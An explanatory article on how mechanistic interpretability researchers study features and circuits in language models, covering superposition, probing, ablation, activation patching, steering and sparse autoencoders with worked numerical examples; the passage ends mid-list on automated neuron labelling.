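# How researchers study features and circuits in neural networks

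## What are features and circuits, and what kinds of study look for them?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. A training procedure sets the network's constants, called weights, by adjusting them example by example until the outputs are right. Engineers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

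Interest in what happens inside neural networks is much older than today's language models. Barez and colleagues trace it to work in the 1980s on how a network can spread one concept over many units, and to a 2014 study that found edge detectors in the early layers of an image classifier. The two main terms most researchers now use, feature and circuit, are more recent. A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the coming output, that a network's internal activity encodes. A *circuit* is the set of parts and connections that accounts for a chosen behaviour. Most current work applies both terms to language models built as transformers, so it helps to know roughly how a transformer computes.

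### Inside a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first looks up each token in a table, which gives a list of numbers, hundreds of them in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Researchers use the term *activation* for any such list computed at one point in the network for a given input. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

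A stack of layers then revises these lists. Each layer contains several *attention heads* and one *MLP block* (short for "multi-layer perceptron"). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it scores the current and earlier tokens for relevance, averages the information they carry, weighted by those scores, and adds the result to that position's list. An MLP block works within a single position. It multiplies the list by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the block's *neurons*. The heads and MLP blocks are the model's *components*.

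Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the whole update in one line. If $h_i^{l}$ is the list for token $i$ after layer $l$, then

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $a_i^{l}$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $f_i^{l}$ from its MLP block. Components only ever add. The running sum is the *residual stream*, and after the last layer a final matrix turns it into one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

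Because each component adds its output to the stream, what a component in layer 2 contributes is still part of the sum in layer 20, unless something in between subtracts it. A layer can therefore affect a much later one without a direct connection. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that multiplying the matrix through which the early layer writes to the stream by the matrix through which the later layer reads from it gives a set of "virtual weights" between the two. They also pointed out that many neurons must share the stream's limited dimensions. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about a hundred to one.

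### Features, directions and superposition

Given the token "dog", a model may represent that the text concerns an animal, and a pet. The simplest guess is that one neuron in the list of numbers represents "pet". A more general guess is that "pet" corresponds to a *direction*, a fixed pattern of proportions across many entries of the list. If feature 1 has direction $W_1$ and strength $x_1$, and feature 2 has direction $W_2$ and strength $x_2$, the activation is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, plus a similar term for each further feature. A single neuron is the special case of a direction along one axis. In word embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as we would expect if gender and royalty were directions.

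One might suppose that a list of two numbers has room for two features at most. It can hold more, at a price. Take three unrelated features, say cats, cars and poetry, and give them directions 120 degrees apart:

- cats: (0.87, 0.5)
- cars: (−0.87, 0.5)
- poetry: (0, −1)

Multiplying each entry of the activation by the matching entry of a feature's direction, then adding the products, gives a reading for that feature. When only cats are present, the readings are 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the others. The ReLU, a standard part of neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0. When cats and cars appear together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both come out at half strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works only if the features seldom appear together. If each appears in one input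 in twenty, independently of the others, two or more appear together in fewer than one input in a hundred.

In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. In the example, the second number is 0.5 for both cats and cars, so the second neuron responds to two unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*.

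Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce this arrangement without anyone designing it. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. The ReLU was essential, because a purely linear network never does better by storing the extra features. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

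Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already found a suggestive case in a real network, the image classifier InceptionV1. *Zoom In* describes a neuron in it that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite this neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no subtle shape common to all of them. Another neuron detected cars cleanly, by wheels below and windows above. In the next layer, the network spread this car feature over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The network had therefore separated cars from dogs and then mixed them, presumably to save neurons.

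*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* notes that superposition implies polysemanticity, because when a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two features lie along the two diagonals of a two-neuron layer, they are at right angles and do not interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. In either case, reading a network neuron by neuron will mislead researchers, so many now train *sparse autoencoders*, auxiliary networks that search for the features' directions.

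Researchers still disagree about how far to trust the idea that features are directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The weak version has plenty of support and is nearly impossible to refute. The survey cites evidence against the strong version from studies in which language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points around a circle. But this evidence is disputable, because *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that such circles can arise from the superposition of features that are each an ordinary direction.

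What researchers find also depends a good deal on which feature they look for. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that tried to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. The same kind of classifier was right 99% of the time when trained to tell whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The information had been there in linear form all along, but researchers had first looked for it in terms of black and white rather than player and opponent.

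Researchers do not agree on what "feature" means. Rai and colleagues reserve the word for properties a human can interpret, while Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that have no natural description in human language. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers use the term for directions, entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and nodes of a circuit. The definition given at the start, a property that activations encode, often as a direction, is broad enough to cover most of these uses.

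### Circuits

To explain how a network comes to encode "car" and what it does next, one needs to study the connections between features. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, with features as nodes and the weights between them as edges. Their clearest example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects curves in a particular orientation. One can see what this neuron computes by looking at its weights. Its inputs include simpler curve detectors from an earlier layer, and the weights from a detector of the same orientation, laid out as a small grid, are positive along the line of a curve and near zero or negative elsewhere.

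In a transformer, every component adds to the residual stream, so the output of any head or MLP block can affect any later one. The graph therefore also has to include edges between layers that are not adjacent. Many researchers use components instead of features as nodes, because the model's architecture already defines its components. GPT-2 small, which is often studied, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a component as a place where computation happens and a feature as a hypothesis about a variable the model uses. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) defines a circuit as any subset of the edges in the graph of components and their connections. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds that a subset worth finding is sparse and responsible for a given behaviour.

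The standard small example comes from Elhage and colleagues' 2021 work on transformers with two layers and no MLP blocks. Given the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", where "Dursley" splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", such a model predicts "urs" using two attention heads. A head in the first layer records, at each token's position, which token came just before, so the position of "urs" is marked as preceded by "D". A head in the second layer, working at the final "D", attends to the position with that mark and raises the logit of "urs". Because the second head depends on the first head's output, these *induction heads* appear only in models with at least two attention layers.

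### Observing and intervening

Suppose a researcher suspects that one attention head carries the country's identity when a model completes "The capital city of France is" with "Paris". The researcher can gather evidence in two ways.

In one kind of study, the researcher observes the model. They can check whether the head places most of its weight on the token "France", or train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to guess the country from the head's output. A positive result means that the information is present, but not necessarily that the model uses it.

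The other is to intervene, which means changing something inside the model during a run and seeing what happens to the answer. Three interventions are common across the field.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. The researcher runs the France prompt but replaces the head's output with zeros, with its average over many prompts, or with its output on another prompt. If "Paris" is no longer the top prediction, the model needed the head. The choice of replacement matters because later layers may never have received zeros from the head in training, so the prediction could change because of the unusual input rather than the loss of information about France. An average is usually safer, but Rai and colleagues give a case where it fails. If a head's normal outputs lie on a circle, their average is in the middle, where no real output falls.

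*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run into another. The researcher needs a *counterfactual prompt*, matched to the original except for the detail that should change the answer, such as "The capital city of Italy is". The usual measure is the *logit difference*, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". It might be +4 on the France prompt and −4 on the Italy prompt. The researcher then reruns the Italy prompt with this one head's activation copied from the France run. If the difference rises to +2, the patch has recovered six of the eight points that separate the two runs, which is strong evidence that the activation carries information about the country. This tests how far the head is sufficient for the answer. Copying the activation from the Italy run into the France run amounts to an ablation, and tests whether the head is necessary.

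In *steering*, the researcher intervenes on a feature. They find a direction for "France", for example by subtracting the average activation on prompts about Italy from the average on prompts about France. They then add this direction to the residual stream while the model processes the Italy prompt. If this makes the model more likely to answer "Paris", the direction influences its behaviour.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran an experiment of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin. It might have memorised the pairing, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. The team identified groups of features for Dallas, for Texas and for naming a capital, then suppressed them one group at a time. Suppressing the Dallas group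 weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the capital-naming ones. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California instead, the model answered Sacramento. The model therefore does use Texas as an intermediate step, although the team also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. They chose this case because the method worked on it, and they estimate that it gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

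### Three claims and the studies that follow from them

Much of this research goes back to three claims that Olah and colleagues put forward in 2020:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

They held that researchers could study both features and circuits rigorously, and that a claim about a circuit is falsifiable because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. They also called their claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, of which two survived and one was badly wrong. They had seven separate lines of argument for the curve detectors, but only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, *universality*,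 based on a few simple visual features that kept turning up in different image classifiers.

Rai and colleagues sort the field's research by the same three objects. In a *feature study*, researchers try to learn what information a model's activations encode. In a *targeted* study, they choose a feature in advance, such as whether the input is Python code, and test whether a given activation encodes it, so they can find only features they thought to look for. In an *open-ended* study, they look for whatever features an activation encodes, without choosing any in advance. This can reveal features no one expected, but the researchers must then work out what those features are.

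A *circuit study* usually starts from a behaviour that the model performs reliably, since a model that fails at a task may have no mechanism for it. Researchers then try to find which components are responsible and how they produce the behaviour. In some circuit studies, they instead start from a single component and try to explain its role across many tasks. This takes longer, because one task may show only part of what the component does.

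A *universality study* repeats feature or circuit studies on several models, or on several tasks within one model, to see how much the results have in common. The models may differ in size, training data, architecture or only the random numbers from which training began. The results generally overlap to some degree. Researchers have done much of their most detailed work on small models, and if features and circuits recur across models, those findings will help them interpret large ones. Otherwise, they will have to interpret every new model from scratch.

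## How do researchers test whether a model represents a feature they have in mind?

To test whether a model represents a feature, researchers need a hypothesis specific enough that it could turn out to be false. It should name the feature, the layer and the token position. For example, the idea that a language model keeps track of whether its text is French is too vague to test, but a researcher can test whether the activations of the MLP neurons in layer 6 differ consistently between tokens of French text and tokens of other text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls targeted studies of this kind concept-based interpretability.

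Researchers then usually collect labelled examples, run the model on them and save the activations. They train a probe on some of the examples and measure how well it predicts the labels of the rest. If the probe does well, they intervene on the model to find out whether its output depends on what the probe detected.

### Collecting the examples

Any French text can serve as a positive example. The negative examples need more thought, because they determine what the probe has to distinguish French from. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the feature "politician". The probe may pick up a broader feature for anything political if the negatives are names of other people, or one for "person" if they are random words. For French, a researcher would want Spanish and Italian among the negatives as well as English.

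The researcher also has to choose which tokens' activations to read. They can use the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole passage, or average the activations over all tokens. Averaging catches the feature wherever it occurs, but it hides which tokens a neuron fired on. A neuron that fires only on French nouns would look like a neuron for French, because nearly every French passage contains nouns.

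The test examples must be separate from the training examples and ideally come from a different source. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for a feature that represents whether the model is being evaluated. It derives a direction from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, then tests it on four datasets that share no prompts with those pairs.

### Two ways to find a direction

The usual probe is a logistic regression. Given an activation $h$, it outputs a probability that the text is French:

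$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each entry of the activation, $w\cdot h$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$, where $y$ is 1 for French text and 0 otherwise. The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space.

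A simpler method, the one that gave the direction for "France" in the steering example, requires no training. The researcher subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones:

$$v=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

This *difference of means* generally points in a different direction from the probe's weights. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers that both rise by 1 when the text is French. Both also vary for unrelated reasons, the second with nine times the variance of the first. The difference of means is (1, 1), but a good classifier gives the noisier number less weight. If the noise is normal and independent, the best weights are proportional to (1, 1/9). *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the classifier's direction a *filter*, because it is the best direction for reading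 the concept, and the difference of means a *pattern*, because it is how the activation moves when the concept changes.

A probe is the natural choice for detecting a feature, and the difference of means for intervening on it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the difference of means for this reason, with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples per concept, holding out a fifth of each class for validation. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) compared the two methods on 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models' output was 26% more sensitive to a push along difference-of-means directions than to a push of the same length along probe directions.

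Shafran and Geva also found that at any point in a text, the output is sensitive to only a few dozen directions, around 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. These directions change with the context. When they restricted probes to this sensitive part of the space, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%.

### Reading the score

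Two measures are more informative than overall accuracy. *Precision* is the share of the tokens flagged as French that really are French. *Recall* is the share of the French tokens that the probe flags. With $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Suppose a probe that reads a single neuron is tested on 200 French tokens and 800 others. It flags 50 tokens, 48 of which are French. Its precision is 48/50, or 96%, but its recall is only 48/200, or 24%. Its accuracy is about 85%, compared with 80% for a probe that never flags anything.

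High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something narrower than French. The researcher looks through the 48 hits and finds that 47 are nouns. The test set contains 52 French nouns, so the neuron detects French nouns with a precision of 47/50 (94%) and a recall of 47/52 (90%). "French noun" is the better hypothesis, but the researcher should test it on new examples because it was based on these.

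If the probe had flagged 400 tokens, including 190 of the 200 French ones, its recall would be 95% and its precision 47.5%. The neuron might then represent something broader than French, such as Romance languages, or it might be polysemantic and respond to French and several unrelated things.

Neurons can be hard to name because they don't always match a familiar category. When Gurnee and colleagues probed a 6.9-billion-parameter model for passive verbs, they found a neuron that fired on all of them, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other past participles. When they probed for verbs in general, they found a neuron that fired on most verbs but not on passive ones.

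### Sparse probing and the French neuron

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features, such as parts of speech and programming languages, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To find which neurons encode each feature, they used *sparse probes*, which give non-zero weight to at most $k$ neurons.

The difficulty is choosing the $k$ neurons. A layer of 10,000 neurons contains about $8\times10^{17}$ different sets of five, far too many to try. The team's main method, *adaptive thresholding*, narrows the field in stages:

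1. Keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples.
2. Train a probe on those neurons.
3. Discard the neurons with the smallest weights and train again on the rest.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller $k$, from 256 down to 1.

They scored each probe by F1, a combination of precision and recall that is high only when both are. If a probe with $k=1$ does well, a single neuron tracks the feature closely. If the probe needs several neurons, the cause could be superposition, or the feature could be made up of simpler ones. For example, neurons for "living", "female" and "footballer" would together pick out living female footballers. The team found what looks like superposition in early layers. Three neurons that each fired on many unrelated phrases all fired on "social security", and the sum of their activations separated that phrase almost perfectly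 from every other combination of tokens observed.

To look for language features, they averaged activations over passages from European Parliament proceedings and found individual neurons that were active almost only on French. Averaging could make a neuron that responds only to French nouns look like one that responds to French in general, so they also recorded the activation on every token.

They then ablated the neuron by setting its value to zero. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% and left other languages nearly unaffected. Ablating one such neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000, raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. The small model clearly depends on its French neuron, but the large one presumably has many other neurons that do related work. Finding a neuron that tracks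 a feature therefore reveals little about how much the model relies on that neuron alone.

Gurnee and colleagues avoided claiming that the neuron represents only French. It also fires on French names in other languages, and any random sample could miss a second meaning that is rare enough. Another of their neurons had an F1 score above 0.95 as a detector of paper titles, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare in ordinary text that they barely affected the score.

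### Could the probe have learned the answer by itself?

A probe is a trained model, so if it is powerful enough, it can learn a task from the labels while using little from the activations beyond the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. If "cat" was assigned "adverb", every "cat" was labelled an adverb. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe can only memorise the tag for each word.

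They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network also learned nearly all of the random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), which may be because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

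*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that the control task is unlike natural language. The control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas in real English a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words. This is a fair objection to treating selectivity as an exact measure of what a model represents, but a less fair one to using it as a warning sign.

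Researchers now often design the control to test for a particular shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

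### Information the model never uses

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the models only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences from these models with 78–83% accuracy, compared with 80–83% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

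Much of the information came from the models' initial word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. When the team started from random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense dropped to 60–63%. A model can therefore represent a feature it doesn't use, either because the feature was left over from earlier training or because it is a property of the words.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a similar gap inside a single probe, which uses the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a statement is true. The study used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into candidate features, then ablated those features in groups. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the model's answer up to 27% of the time. Ablating a group of the same size that mattered only to the probe flipped it 6% of the time, and ablating a random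 group flipped it 1% of the time. The probe's weights alone were not enough to tell which features belonged to which group.

Researchers therefore need to intervene. One approach, *concept erasure*, removes the information and measures what the model can no longer do. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. Equal averages are enough because a linear probe's average score on French text depends only on the average activation for French text. If the French and non-French averages are equal, the probe gives both the same average score and can't do better than a constant guess.

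To erase "French", then, one has to make the two averages coincide while changing the activations as little as possible. For a feature with two classes, the solution in *LEACE* reduces to

$$h' = h-\frac{f\cdot(h-\mu)}{f\cdot v}\,v$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all examples, $v$ is the difference of means (the pattern) and $f$ is the direction of the best linear classifier (the filter). The method uses the filter to measure how French an activation is, and subtracts that amount along the pattern.

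Erasing a feature at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can recompute it from the surrounding text. *LEACE* therefore also introduces *concept scrubbing*, which erases the feature at every layer in turn, and uses it to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech. If the model's predictions get worse, it was probably using the feature or something closely correlated with it. If they don't get worse, that is weaker evidence that the model wasn't using the feature, because erasure is guaranteed only to stop linear probes from detecting it, and the model's own nonlinear layers might still do so.

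Steering tests the opposite intervention, adding the feature where it was absent. Activations tend to be longer in larger models, so the same push can be large in one model and negligible in another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends setting the push as a fraction $c$ of the activation's own length:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v$$

It also recommends choosing the direction and settings on one set of examples and scoring them on another, as one would with a probe.

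A model may use a feature even when steering with it fails. Shafran and Geva found that while the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability gained through steering went to tokens already among the model's top 2.5%. So pushing a model toward French in the middle of a list of English surnames may do very little, even along the right direction. In some contexts, steering along that direction can make the concept less likely to appear.

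### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied most of these steps to the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

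The team averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged the results over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of properties unrelated to emotion.

They then checked the resulting vectors on material unlike the stories. In a large collection of other documents, the vectors responded most strongly to passages that expressed the matching emotion. The team also wrote prompts that suggested an emotion without naming it, and others in which only a number changed. In one, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the dose in milligrams ranged from safe to dangerous. The vectors' activations changed with the dose, so they could not have been responding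 only to emotional vocabulary.

For the causal test, the team asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and turned its choices into scores using Elo, the rating system used in chess. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher it tended to score (a correlation of 0.71). For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74. The team then steered with one vector at a time on the tokens describing half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors they tried, the effect of steering with a vector closely followed its original correlation with the scores (r = 0.85).

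That last result is the most persuasive, because it would be hard to get from vectors that merely disrupted the model. But the push was large, at half the average length of the residual stream, and the experiment tested which described activities the model said it would choose, not what it does in practice. The labels also reflect what the model wrote when asked for a given emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

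### Testing without a probe

Training a probe requires labelled data, and the probe can only choose among the classes in its labels. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) avoids both limitations by having a language model describe the activation in words. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model's activation for "United States" carries the country's largest city. They run the model on a sentence that mentions the United States and save the activation at "States". They then run the model on a second prompt, "The largest city in x", replace the activation at "x" with the saved one, and let the model continue. If it writes "New York City", the answer could be decoded from the activation.

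The researcher chooses a target prompt, a model to run it on, a position in the prompt, a layer of the model, and a function that adapts the activation if this second model differs from the first. In the simplest case, both models are the same and the function leaves the activation unchanged.

In tests on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, Patchscopes was significantly more accurate than a logistic probe on six of 12 tasks and significantly less accurate on one. When the task was to identify a country's currency, Patchscopes scored 51% and the probe scored 18%. The comparison somewhat favoured Patchscopes, because half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples for training the probe, and a Patchscope counted as correct if the answer appeared after patching into any target layer.

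The method can also reveal information that a probe with fixed classes would miss. Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched activations from the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a prompt that asked for a description. With activations from the first two layers, the output described a country in the United Kingdom. With those from the fifth, it described the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and with those from the sixth, Diana herself. The model apparently assembled the name from its last word backwards. Rai and colleagues point out that abstract features are harder to test this way, because someone has to write a prompt that gets the model to express them.

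A more serious problem is that the layers after the patch can add information. If the model answers "dollar", the activation may have contained the currency, or only "United States", with the later layers supplying the currency. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this by giving Llama 3.1 8B the original text and the question, but no activation. It averaged 64% on six of the tasks, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. Good performance on such tasks is therefore not evidence that the activation holds anything beyond the identity of the input. When Li and colleagues set up the describing model to contain facts that the model under study lacked, its descriptions often reflected the information it contained itself.

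The same difficulty affects newer methods that train a language model to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains such models to accept any question in plain language, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that these models can score well by reconstructing the input text from the activation and using that text to answer. A fairer test uses questions whose answers are not in the text. *Activation Oracles* does this with fine-tuned models, whose activations encode information that is not in the prompt.

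## How do researchers find features nobody thought to look for?

An open-ended study doesn't start from a named feature, so researchers work in two steps. First they *observe* a neuron, a direction or a whole activation by collecting evidence about it, such as the passages on which a neuron fires. Then they *explain* the evidence. A person or a language model describes what it has in common, and someone checks the description against new text.

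### Top-activating text

The simplest way to observe a neuron is to run the model over a large body of text, record the neuron's activation on every token, and read the passages where it was highest. If the top 20 are all in French, a natural hypothesis is that the neuron responds to French.

The passages that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead researchers because they show only the top of its activation range. A neuron might respond most strongly to French and half as strongly to chemical formulas and dates, but its top 20 passages would all be French. Careful researchers also read passages from the middle and bottom of the range.

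Even then, researchers looking at a polysemantic neuron find a mix of unrelated topics. The usual explanation is superposition, but Cammarata disputes it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, despite having co-written the 2020 paper that described the cat-and-car neuron. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but Cammarata reports that 99–100% of them are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Cammarata extends the argument to language models as a working hypothesis. If it holds there, researchers can interpret neurons directly and won't need most of the methods described below.

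### Projecting onto the vocabulary

Researchers can also look at what a neuron does to the output. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Multiplying that vector by the model's final matrix, $W_U$, shows how much the neuron directly raises or lowers the logit of every token. If the logits of "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday" rise the most, the neuron promotes days of the week.

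The *logit lens* applies the same idea to a whole activation:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its final matrix. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes this as finding which token the model would produce if no later layer added anything.

Projection reveals only what directly affects the output. In the "Mr Dursley" example, the first head adds information that the second head uses. That information doesn't promote any word by itself, so its projection may look like a list of unrelated tokens. The logit lens also assumes that a concept has the same direction in every layer, which is a poor assumption for early layers.

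### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a *latent*. The SAE has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e), \qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

The encoder gives every latent a strength of zero or more. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of $W_d$, by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts both halves to minimise

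$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The decoder's directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

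Take an activation of two numbers and a dictionary of three latents:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) |
| Noun | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Code | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

Suppose the activation is (2.6, 0.8) and both biases are zero. The encoder computes 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2 for "French", 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 for "noun" and −2.56 for "code", which the ReLU turns into 0. The decoder then computes 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), which matches the activation exactly. The SAE has split the activation into two latents, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the loss is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3.

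A single latent pointing along (2.6, 0.8) could reproduce the same activation with a strength of 2.72, for a loss of only 0.272. If French nouns were common enough in the training text, the SAE might therefore learn "French noun" as one latent, even if the model represents the two properties separately. This is one reason to doubt that every latent is a feature of the model.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues did much to establish the method for language models in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. Training produces only numbered latents, so the team labelled them by looking at which text activated each one and which tokens each one made more likely. They found latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The neuron that best matched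 the Arabic latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

### Writing and scoring labels

Bricken and colleagues compared latents with neurons by having an annotator score them on a rubric without knowing which was which. The annotator wrote a hypothesis for each, then scored their confidence in it, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the promoted tokens. The passages came from the full range of activation levels, which avoids the problem with looking only at top examples. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning the annotator usually couldn't form any hypothesis about a neuron.

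No annotator can do this for hundreds of thousands of units. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated the work in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), using GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a label.
2. Given only the label and new text, GPT-4 predicts the activation on each token.
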